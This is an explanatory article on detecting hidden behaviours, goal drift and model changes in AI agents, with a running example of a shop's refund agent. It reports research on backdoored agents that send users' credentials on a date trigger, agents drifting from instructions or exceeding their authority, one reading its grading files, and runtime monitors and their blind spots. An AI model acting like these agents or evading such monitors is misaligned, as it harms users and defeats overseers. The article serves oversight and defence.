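Researchers deliberately plant hidden behaviours in models because detection is easier to measure when they know what the behaviour is. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models whose hidden conditional behaviour survived safety training. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues studied programming agents that worked normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents also made an unauthorised tool call that sent the user's credentials elsewhere.

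The test set contained 1,000 requests, each in two versions, one with an earlier date and one with the later date. The six affected agents made the extra call in at least 99.6% of runs with the later date and at most 0.6% with an earlier date. Anyone who tried the right year and compared tool calls would have noticed the difference immediately. Reading the agents' replies would not have helped, because at temperature zero none mentioned the extra call.

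Standard benchmarks did not reveal the behaviour either. Pallakonda and colleagues compared the affected agents with clean ones on four tests of safety and factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the larger affected model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. On XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, the affected models did better than the clean ones. The larger model showed a sizeable gap on one of the other tests, but this could be due to chance because there was only one clean model for comparison. The benchmark questions don't contain the condition, so an agent can score normally and still misbehave whenever the condition holds.

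A runtime monitor, which checks each tool call before it runs, worked much better and needed no access to the model. A small classifier first rates the call as safe, warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation that led to the call and judges whether the user's request justified it.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
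| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Judge reviews warning and critical calls (Qwen3.5-2B) | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Judge reviews critical calls (Qwen3.5-2B) | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Judge reviews critical calls (GPT-5 nano) | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Judge reviews critical calls (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version with 1.73% false positives. Their test used 10,007 calls, but every malicious call contained the same command, each time in a different conversation. The 100% detection rate therefore shows that the monitor consistently catches one command, although the classifier had not seen it in training. The false-positive rate is more informative because the legitimate calls covered thousands of commands.

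The test also contained a much larger share of malicious calls than real traffic does. The smallest judge caught 99.94% of the malicious calls and missed two, which implies that about a third of all calls were malicious. In live use nearly every call is legitimate, so the judge would review roughly 16% of calls instead of the 43% it reviewed in the test, and most alarms would be false.

The support agent is a harder case because an unjustified $80 refund looks like any other refund, while a command that uploads credentials looks dangerous by itself. The shop would have to send every payment to the judge, along with the refund rules and the order.

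Pallakonda and colleagues also tried two methods that need more access. One is high-temperature probing, in which a tester gives the agent ordinary requests at an unusually high temperature. The agent sometimes then makes the hidden call even though the condition that normally triggers it is absent. At a temperature of 2.0, affected agents made the call in 2% to 4% of runs, while clean agents never made it in 12,000 runs. If the rate is 2%, about 150 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

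The researchers looked for the hidden behaviour by searching for the text of a command they already knew. A tester who didn't know what to look for would have to distinguish the behaviour from ordinary mistakes, and agents make many of those at the higher temperature. One of the affected agents chose the right legitimate call in 69% of runs, down from 90% at temperature zero.

The weight audit compares a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with those of the original model it was built from. The largest shift from the original was 2.2 times as large in the affected models as in a clean model at the smaller size, and 1.46 times as large at the bigger size. To make this comparison, the auditor has to train a clean model with the same recipe, which the publisher may have described wrongly. A site that distributes models could run this audit, but a shop that rents its model can't,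 because it can't see the weights.

All these results come from two small models in one family, with one condition and one kind of harmful call. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend varying the context, tools and temperature, and testing more intensively wherever behaviour begins to change, but they leave open how to build such tests.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

The date test worked because someone thought to test dates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that requires access to the model's internals but no guess about the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's replies.

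| Method | Access | Needed beforehand | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Tool calls and conversation | Labelled examples of safe and dangerous calls | 10,007 calls, one malicious command |
| High-temperature probing | A model the tester can run at any temperature | A way to recognise the harmful call | Six affected agents, 1,000 requests |
| Weight audit | Weights | A clean model trained with the same recipe | Two model sizes |
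| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Internal activations | A clean model and about 10,000 harmless prompts | 12 models, 5,180 prompts |
| Semantic drift analysis | Replies | Replies known to be safe | One model, 40 replies |

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues has three steps:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean and train it until its activations on harmless prompts match those of the suspect model.
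2. Give both models a wide range of new prompts.
3. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

One version of the score for a prompt $x$ adds up the differences over the model's layers $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert_2$$

Harmless prompts don't set off the hidden behaviour, so the clean model never learns to imitate it. The two models' activations therefore differ most on prompts at or near the trigger, which gives the investigator a clue even when no prompt matches the trigger exactly. One suspect model had a planted response to people who expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, although its prompts discussed the books without expressing obsession.

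For the eight models with planted triggers, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.16 to 0.31. This is good evidence that the method can narrow a search, but weaker evidence that it would find an unknown problem, because the researchers placed a few groups close to the triggers. The same language model also wrote the prompts and judged which were relevant. An investigator who examined every group in the top 5% would have 26 to check even for a clean model.

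The signal was weak for suspected political censorship in two released Chinese models, and for one of them the ten highest-ranked groups contained nothing relevant. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, there are no related topics to help testers find it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

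Semantic drift analysis converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the distance from the average of replies known to be safe:

$$d(r) = 1 - \cos(e_r, c_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $e_r$ is the list of numbers for the reply and $c_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe average. The system also inserts questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", and raises an alarm if either check finds something unusual.

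Zanbaghi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy, with 85% of the planted replies caught and no false alarms. The evidence is thin. They used five prompts, which produced 20 safe replies and 20 planted ones, and they don't describe any separate data for checking the alarm thresholds they chose. The printed counts of correct and incorrect results don't match the 20/20 split. With only 20 safe replies, finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Every planted reply also contained the same hostile phrase, so a simple text search would have caught them all.

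The method also works only if the replies it checks include a triggered one, and in this experiment the researchers supplied the trigger. It doesn't check tool calls, so it would not detect a wrong refund that came with a normal reply.

### Drift within long runs

Run length is harder to set than a date because the tester has to supply everything that happened earlier in the run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulated investment fund for this purpose. An agent traded shares over many steps, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It also received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change.

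To measure distance from the original goal, they compared the agent's purchases with those in a run without pressure:

$$\text{drift} = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invested in shares matching its goal. If it invested 80% this way in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, drift is 0.2. If the fraction rises under pressure, drift is zero. The scores are averages over 20 versions of each simulation, which differed in details such as the messages the agent received.

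When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 steps of pressure against it. Telling them to pursue only that goal nearly eliminated the drift. The models had more difficulty returning to the original goal after pursuing a temporary one for up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs.

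Agents were worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones, so a test should check for missing actions as well as wrong ones. For example, if the shop tells its agent to hold refunds for late parcels during a courier strike, the test should check that the agent pays the held refunds once the strike ends.

Length alone explained little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, drift was usually much lower. Drift was higher when they filled the history with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, which suggests that agents partly copy their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant. Still, padding a conversation with filler is probably a poor way to test how an agent behaves over a long run.

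Those four models are now old. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step test with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift. They used a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

At step $t$, $A_t$ is the amount in shares that match the goal, $M_t$ is the amount in shares that oppose it, and $B_t$ is the total budget. If $80 of a $100 budget is in matching shares and $20 is in opposing ones, the score is 0.2.

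The newer models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognised the goal but failed to restore the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the settings. The researchers used only ten versions of each simulation, and tests in a second environment, a hospital emergency room, showed that the effect depended heavily on the environment.

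This matters to the shop whenever a new agent takes over open conversations after a model update. The new agent might behave well in conversations it handles from the start, but still continue a series of excessive refunds that the old agent began. Deployment simulation also puts the new agent into conversations that the old one started, so some of the misbehaviour it finds may be a continuation of the old agent's.

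Drift can also begin within a short sequence of tasks, in an agent that showed none at first. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In half of the experiments, the code comments contained arguments against the rule. The researchers checked the resulting code automatically for violations. Comparing the runs with and without these comments is a matched-pair test of the effect of pressure.

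In one experiment, the agent was instructed to save time by skipping an extra login check, while the comments favoured the check. GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth step, so a test of only the first task would have missed the violations. The agent moved towards the more secure option, but it still disobeyed its instructions. With ten runs per experiment, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

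*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) separated the effect of user pressure from that of conversation length more directly. Seven models revised research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget, in 2,116 runs. Conversations lasted either one turn or six. In some six-turn conversations the user only wrote "Continue", while in others the user kept asking for something more novel or more elaborate. Pressure lowered the score for following the constraints by about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with neutral conversations of the same length. Human raters found a violation in 7.7% of the one-turn proposals they checked and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

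When asked, the models restated the original brief with 97.3% accuracy, even while their proposals broke its constraints. The share of pressured runs in which a model both restated the brief accurately and broke it ranged from 7.9% to 93.4% with one judge and from 42.1% to 98.7% with another, so the levels are unreliable. Arike and colleagues had found that models which drifted more were also more likely to misstate their goal. A wrong answer to "What are your instructions?" is therefore a useful warning, but a right answer is weak evidence that the agent is following its instructions.

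An agent can also exceed its authority without pressure or a long history. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting forbidden shortcut. They counted a run as drifting if any tool call matched a list of forbidden calls. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, the most capable models drifted in 43% to 61% of their runs, mostly by collecting unneeded data early on. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the models, these rates don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. In a check of 20 tasks, people judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them.

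A model could drift rarely in these tests and still fail most of its tasks. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in 3% of runs but completed 27% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% and drifted in 57% of runs. The shop should count the runs in which the agent both finishes the task and stays within its limits.

The result also depends on which actions the test counts. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent searched a contact list and emailed people while a user pressed it to reach more of them. In all 15 runs it dropped a required filter from at least one search, but it contacted people outside the permitted group in only two. Checking only the sent emails would have put the failure rate at 13% instead of 100%. When the user sent six messages pressing the agent instead of three, the number of runs in which it contacted people outside the group rose from two to four, which could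 easily be chance. Describing the purpose vaguely, still with six messages, raised the number to 13.

Averages over a whole run can hide where drift occurs. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults. About 10% of the assistant's turns departed from its assigned role or procedure. In sessions about physical wellness, the share rose from 3% in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% in the seventh tenth. People may raise different subjects at that stage, so the rise may not be due to position alone.

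The shop can separate these explanations by placing the same request at different points in a conversation. A customer asks for a $140 refund, above the agent's $100 limit, after 1, 20 or 50 messages. In one version the earlier messages are routine, and in another the customer keeps asking for exceptions. A third version adds replies in which the agent wrongly granted those exceptions. If the agent exceeds the limit only in the third version, its earlier mistakes are the likely cause, and starting a new conversation after a mistake may help more than shortening every conversation.

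## Checking whether the underlying model has changed

The shop rents its model, so it can't be sure that the model it tested last week is the one answering its customers today. Its agent sends each request to an endpoint, an internet address where a provider runs a model under a stated name. The provider can change the weights behind that name, add hidden instructions, or move the model to different chips or server software. It can also quantise the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to reduce running costs.

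Some of these changes are accidents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with altered hidden instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Rerunning the whole regression suite every hour would catch many such changes, but it would be very expensive. A model-identity check is a much smaller test that the shop can run often to find out when the suite needs rerunning.

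### Rerunning a benchmark

One check is to rerun a fixed set of questions and compare the scores. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT this way in 2023, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions. The study is therefore not evidence of unannounced changes to a model that keeps the same name.

Benchmarks are useful because they measure whether a model's answers are right, but running them often is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also hides changes in how the model words them.

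### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of the model's replies. Its main experiments use 25 prompts and about ten replies to each. The shop could collect such a sample now and another next month. If the model hasn't changed, a new reply should resemble an old reply to the same prompt about as closely as two old replies resemble each other.

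The maximum mean discrepancy turns this idea into a number. It is the average similarity between two old replies, plus the average similarity between two new ones, minus twice the average similarity between an old reply and a new one. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where two replies have the same token or character. Suppose old replies match each other at 30% of positions, new replies match each other at 34%, and old replies match new ones at 27%. The discrepancy is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27, or 0.10. It would be close to zero if the model had not changed.

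In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantised models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their text. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

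A large distance between two versions doesn't necessarily mean that one performs worse. On programming problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences, partly because two versions can fail the same problems in different ways.

Later evidence is less favourable to the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that its power to detect quantisation in smaller models was usually close to 5%, no better than chance. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, because providers' server software differed. The shop can reduce this second problem by comparing an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. It has little choice with a closed model, because it can't run a trusted copy. For the same reason, it can't use a rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025), which checks the endpoint's tokens against the probabilities from a local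 copy.

An agent's tool choices may be more useful than its wording for detecting a model change. *AgentProv* (2026) treats two responses as similar only if the type of request and the chosen tool are the same. The shop could send the model 20 fixed complaints with its usual tool descriptions and compare how often it chooses an order lookup, a help-page search or a refund. This test would miss a change that appears only in other complaints, or only in the amount refunded.

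### Tracking token probabilities

Along with the reply, some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These log probabilities contain more information than the one token the model happened to pick, so a much smaller test can detect a change. The method of Chauvin and colleagues has four steps:

1. Send a short prompt repeatedly. They use the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the log probabilities for that token and its most likely alternatives. A test compares ten replies from the baseline period with ten later ones.
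2. Average the log probability of each possible first token within each set of ten. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of averages.
4. Judge the distance with a permutation test. Mix the 20 replies together, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the distance again. After many random splits, the p-value is the fraction that gave a distance at least as large as the real one.

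With $m$ tokens, the distance in step 3 is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,\bar a_i^{\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\text{new}}\,\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −2.4 in the baseline and now have −0.7, −1.0 and −2.1. The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so $S$ is 0.23. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a distance that large, the p-value is 0.4%, and the shop has good evidence of a change. The shop needs the permutation test because numerical noise on the servers makes log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same.

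Further training and quantisation typically alter weights throughout the model, which also affects its answers to unrelated prompts. Even the prompt "x" could therefore reveal a change in how a model handles refunds. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, worked only about 1% better.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the three kinds of check on five small open models. They made 58 altered versions of each model by training it further, adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a comparison involving an altered model gives a larger distance than a comparison of the original with itself. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

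| Check | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

The intervals for the benchmark and token probabilities overlap a good deal, so the clearest difference between them is cost. The yearly figures assume one reply to each prompt per hour at GPT-4.1's prices. A full test every hour, with ten new replies to each prompt, would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for token probabilities and more than $3,000 for the benchmark.

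Token probabilities had a larger advantage in detecting some small changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the benchmark was reliable only once one in 16 had been removed, and model equality testing only once half had been. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does.

The team then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to models with public weights. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm.

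Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The monitor raised an alarm only at 12 standard deviations above the recent average, so it probably missed small changes that the laboratory test would have caught.

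The main obstacle to using this method is that most of the endpoints the team could reach don't return log probabilities. Only 164 of 710 (23%) did on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. A provider can also make the test more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

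### Endpoints that return only text

A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that works without log probabilities. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, tiny numerical differences decide which of these tokens the model writes. If a prompt used to produce "Yes" and "No" about equally often and now always produces "Yes", the model has probably changed.

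To find such prompts, they send many short candidates three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They record 50 replies to each chosen prompt as a baseline, and later tests use three replies to each of five prompts. Using several prompts matters because three replies to a prompt with two equally likely answers agree a quarter of the time by chance. If nothing has changed, the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

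Hourly tests cost about $2.20 a year and had an AUC of 0.9 on altered open models. In 23 days of daily tests on 53 live endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

The team found border inputs on 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. All 131 cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so coverage may differ for the more expensive models that many agents use. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, which made the first token invisible.

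Each endpoint needs its own border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. It combines the results over time using e-values, so the shop can check the evidence after every round.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these checks is evidence that the system behind the endpoint has changed, but not that the agent's actions have become worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens had different text but the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text. After an alarm, the shop should rerun its regression suite and compare the results with the stored baseline. If the agent still behaves acceptably, the shop can keep running it and record a new baseline for the identity check.

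A lack of alerts from a monitor is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if a fault affects only some requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a monitor that sends one request an hour will encounter the fault about once every five days, and one odd result has little effect on a daily average.

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

That 0.8% comes from a real case described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Overlapping faults made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025, and the company traced the faults to its servers and their software.

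| Began | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 25 August | One group of servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and syntax errors in code |
| 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips | The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

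The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their later messages were likely to go there too, so some people had persistently poor results while others noticed nothing.

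Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups first. They missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and finishes the task. The compiler fault could also appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

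Anthropic later developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added a pre-release test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

A customer's identity check might have missed some of these faults. The compiler fault arose while the servers were choosing a token, so probabilities computed before that step could have looked normal. At its worst, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but only 0.18% on Amazon's, so the shop should send its test prompts through the same service as its customers' requests.

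### A worse agent on an unchanged model

By contrast, Anthropic traced the Claude Code problems of 2026 to the software and settings around the model: the idle-session bug, the instruction to write shorter replies and the lower reasoning effort. It reported that its API, through which other companies use Claude, was unaffected. An identity check on the API would therefore have found no change, even though Claude Code had become worse.

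In March Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits could make the program appear frozen. The company's tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change in April.

Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that some users suspected Anthropic of trying to save money. OpenAI faced similar suspicions over GPT-4 in 2023 and denied making significant changes after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. An identity check can help settle such disputes if the provider changed the model, but not if it changed only the product around it.

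At first, neither Anthropic's staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes made the idle-session bug harder to find: an internal experiment with message queues, and a new way of displaying the model's reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's instructions, and to release changes gradually if they could make the agent less capable.

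The same faults affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A shop that built its support agent with this toolkit could have received a worse harness in a routine update. Such a shop should pin the toolkit's version and rerun the regression suite before installing a new one.

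## Choosing which signals to monitor in production

The shop also has to monitor the agent in production, because customers, couriers and the agent's own notes can change even when the model and toolkit are pinned. It could measure dozens of signals in every run, but its staff can investigate only a few alarms a day. The table compares eight candidate signals.

| Signal | Shift it reveals | What else moves it | Can the agent's own account mislead it? | Cost |
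|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in payment, email, system and network records | Policy, including actions missing from the trace | Retries by other software, new tools | No | Access to the records, storage |
| Tool names, arguments, destinations and order | Policy; tool results also reveal environment shifts | A different mix of requests | Not if the control code writes the log | Low |
| Steps, retries and cost | Environment, such as a failing tool; loops | Harder requests, busy servers | No | Very low |
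| Judged outcomes | Policy, such as pursuing the wrong goal | A new version of the judge | Yes, if the judge trusts the reply | A model call or staff time per case |
| Permission requests and refusals | Policy near the agent's limits | More claims above the limit | Yes, if it says it refused but acted | Low |
| Written reasoning | Policy, sometimes before the agent acts | A new model or writing style | Yes | A model call per trace |
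| Token probabilities and embeddings | Unusual text, from any kind of shift | Topic, language, model | Partly, since they measure its text | Low, where available |
| Users' corrections and complaints | Any harm that users notice | Seasons, prices, late parcels | Yes, if users believe a false reply | Staff time, long delays |

### Effects recorded outside the agent

The shop's control code logs every tool call, but one call can start a program that does many other things. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records those things from outside the agent. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logs network traffic and system calls, including those of every program the agent starts. A system call is a program's request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address.

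In one example, an agent runs a script labelled as a cache refresh. The trace contains a single command, which finished successfully, but the system calls show an upload program opening the user's private key and then connecting to an outside address.

The researchers also looked for hidden activity in ordinary successful work. They ran three recent models on 77 tasks, three times each. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test, so a monitor that checked only the final result would have approved them. Two of the researchers inspected the system records for these combinations. In 16, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, most often network access that nobody had requested. In 15, the agent reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied for the task. One of the models read the files used to grade it in six combinations.

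To compare runs automatically, *AgentSpy* counts the commands, files and network hosts in each run and converts the counts into shares. The similarity of two runs for one type of resource is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{m}{2-m}$$

Here $m$ is the overlap between the two runs, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each resource. If one run makes half its connections to the order database and half to the payment service, and another makes all of them to the order database, the overlap is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.5/1.5, or a third. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more alike than sets of runs that included another task. This was an easy test, because the researchers chose the other task to be as different as possible. A change in how an agent handles one type of refund would be harder to detect.

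*AgentSpy* can also apply fixed rules, such as "never read a private key". In 50 runs, half of them with a malicious instruction in the agent's guidance files, the agent carried out the harmful action 18 times. The rules caught 14 of these and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved a harmful setting inside a folder where the agent was allowed to write. With only 32 harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Monitoring did not slow the agent significantly, but with ten runs per condition, the test could detect only a large slowdown.

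These were programming agents, but the shop's support agent doesn't run programs. Its system calls would show only that it contacted the payment service, not whether it refunded $18 or $180. The useful outside records are the payment ledger, the mail server's log and the order database's access log. Staff should investigate any payment without a matching refund call in the trace, and any refund call without a matching payment.

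### Changes that tool counts don't show

A chart of how often the agent uses each tool is easy to build but can miss serious changes. Suppose the support agent sends 1,000 emails a week, so the chart shows the same email count each week. In one week, 980 go to the address on the customer's order and 20 go to staff. In the next, 940 go to the order's address, 20 to staff and 40 to addresses found nowhere in the customer's account.

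The shop should record whether each address is on the order, belongs to staff, or neither. Logging the raw addresses wouldn't help much, since most customers are new. Destinations matter for other agents too. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent that already had the correct data uploaded it, without permission, to a public website so that it would have a web address to cite.

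The order of calls can also change while the counts stay the same. These are two short sets of traces:

- January: three runs of lookup, refund, email; one run of lookup, email.
- February: two runs of refund, lookup, email; one run of lookup, refund, email; one run of lookup, email.

Both months contain four lookups, three refunds and four emails. A transition table, which counts what the agent did after each action, shows the difference:

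| After | Next action | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Lookup | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Start | Refund | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Lookup | Refund | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Lookup | Email | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Refund | Email | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Refund | Lookup | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Email | End | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In February, the agent started two of its four runs by paying a refund before reading the order. Four runs a month are too few for a firm conclusion, because chance alone would put both refund-first runs in February about 21% of the time. With 40 runs a month in the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The shop should also make a separate table for each type of request, so that a change in the mix of requests isn't mistaken for a change in the agent's behaviour.

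The table covers only consecutive actions. If the agent normally reads the order, searches the help pages and then issues a refund, it could stop reading the order without changing the step from search to refund. *SafetyDrift* (2026) instead tracks which data the agent has accessed so far in the run, which abilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible, then calculates the chance of eventually reaching a violation. Suppose an agent that has read private data has a 2% chance at each step of sending it outside, an 18% chance of finishing safely and an 80% chance of staying in the same state. The chance $h$ of an eventual leak satisfies $h = 0.02 + 0.80h$, so it is 10%.

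The paper reports that its monitor predicted 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with an 11.8% false-positive rate. The early warning is useful, but stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

*Agent Drift* proposes a chi-squared test for tool counts, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another) for tool order, and a comparison of distributions for arguments. Edit distance would detect the difference between January and February, but the chi-squared test would not. The paper combines these and nine other measures into one weighted index, which could hide a large change in a single measure, so the shop should chart each measure separately.

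Tool results belong in the log as well, because they can reveal an environment shift. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu et al., 2026) describes an Amazon agent that diagnoses warehouse alarms. Its tools always return the same output for the same input, and every call logs the tool's version, inputs and outputs. A second agent reviews these logs in batches and has found changes in the underlying data that no single trace would reveal. The shop that runs the support agent could count the status words returned by the agent's order lookup. A sudden rise in "closed" would expose the warehouse's new wording before anyone reviewed the missing refunds.

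### Steps, retries and cost

The control code can count steps and retries, and the provider's bill records the tokens, so these signals need no new system. If the courier's tracking page starts timing out, retries will probably rise before complaints do.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that failing runs tend to be longer, and that much of the reported success of failure detectors comes from simple patterns like this. The paper also examined monitors that try to identify the decisive mistake in a run. A rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, but this was due to how people had labelled the data. When replay confirmed which step was decisive, the rule did little better than chance. A team considering an elaborate monitor should first check that it beats a simple limit on run length.

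A long run can also mean the request was hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a failure predictor's score reflects the task's difficulty rather than problems in the current run. The support agent will use more steps for a customer with nine orders than for a customer with one, so the shop should compare similar cases.

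### Judged outcomes and exact checks

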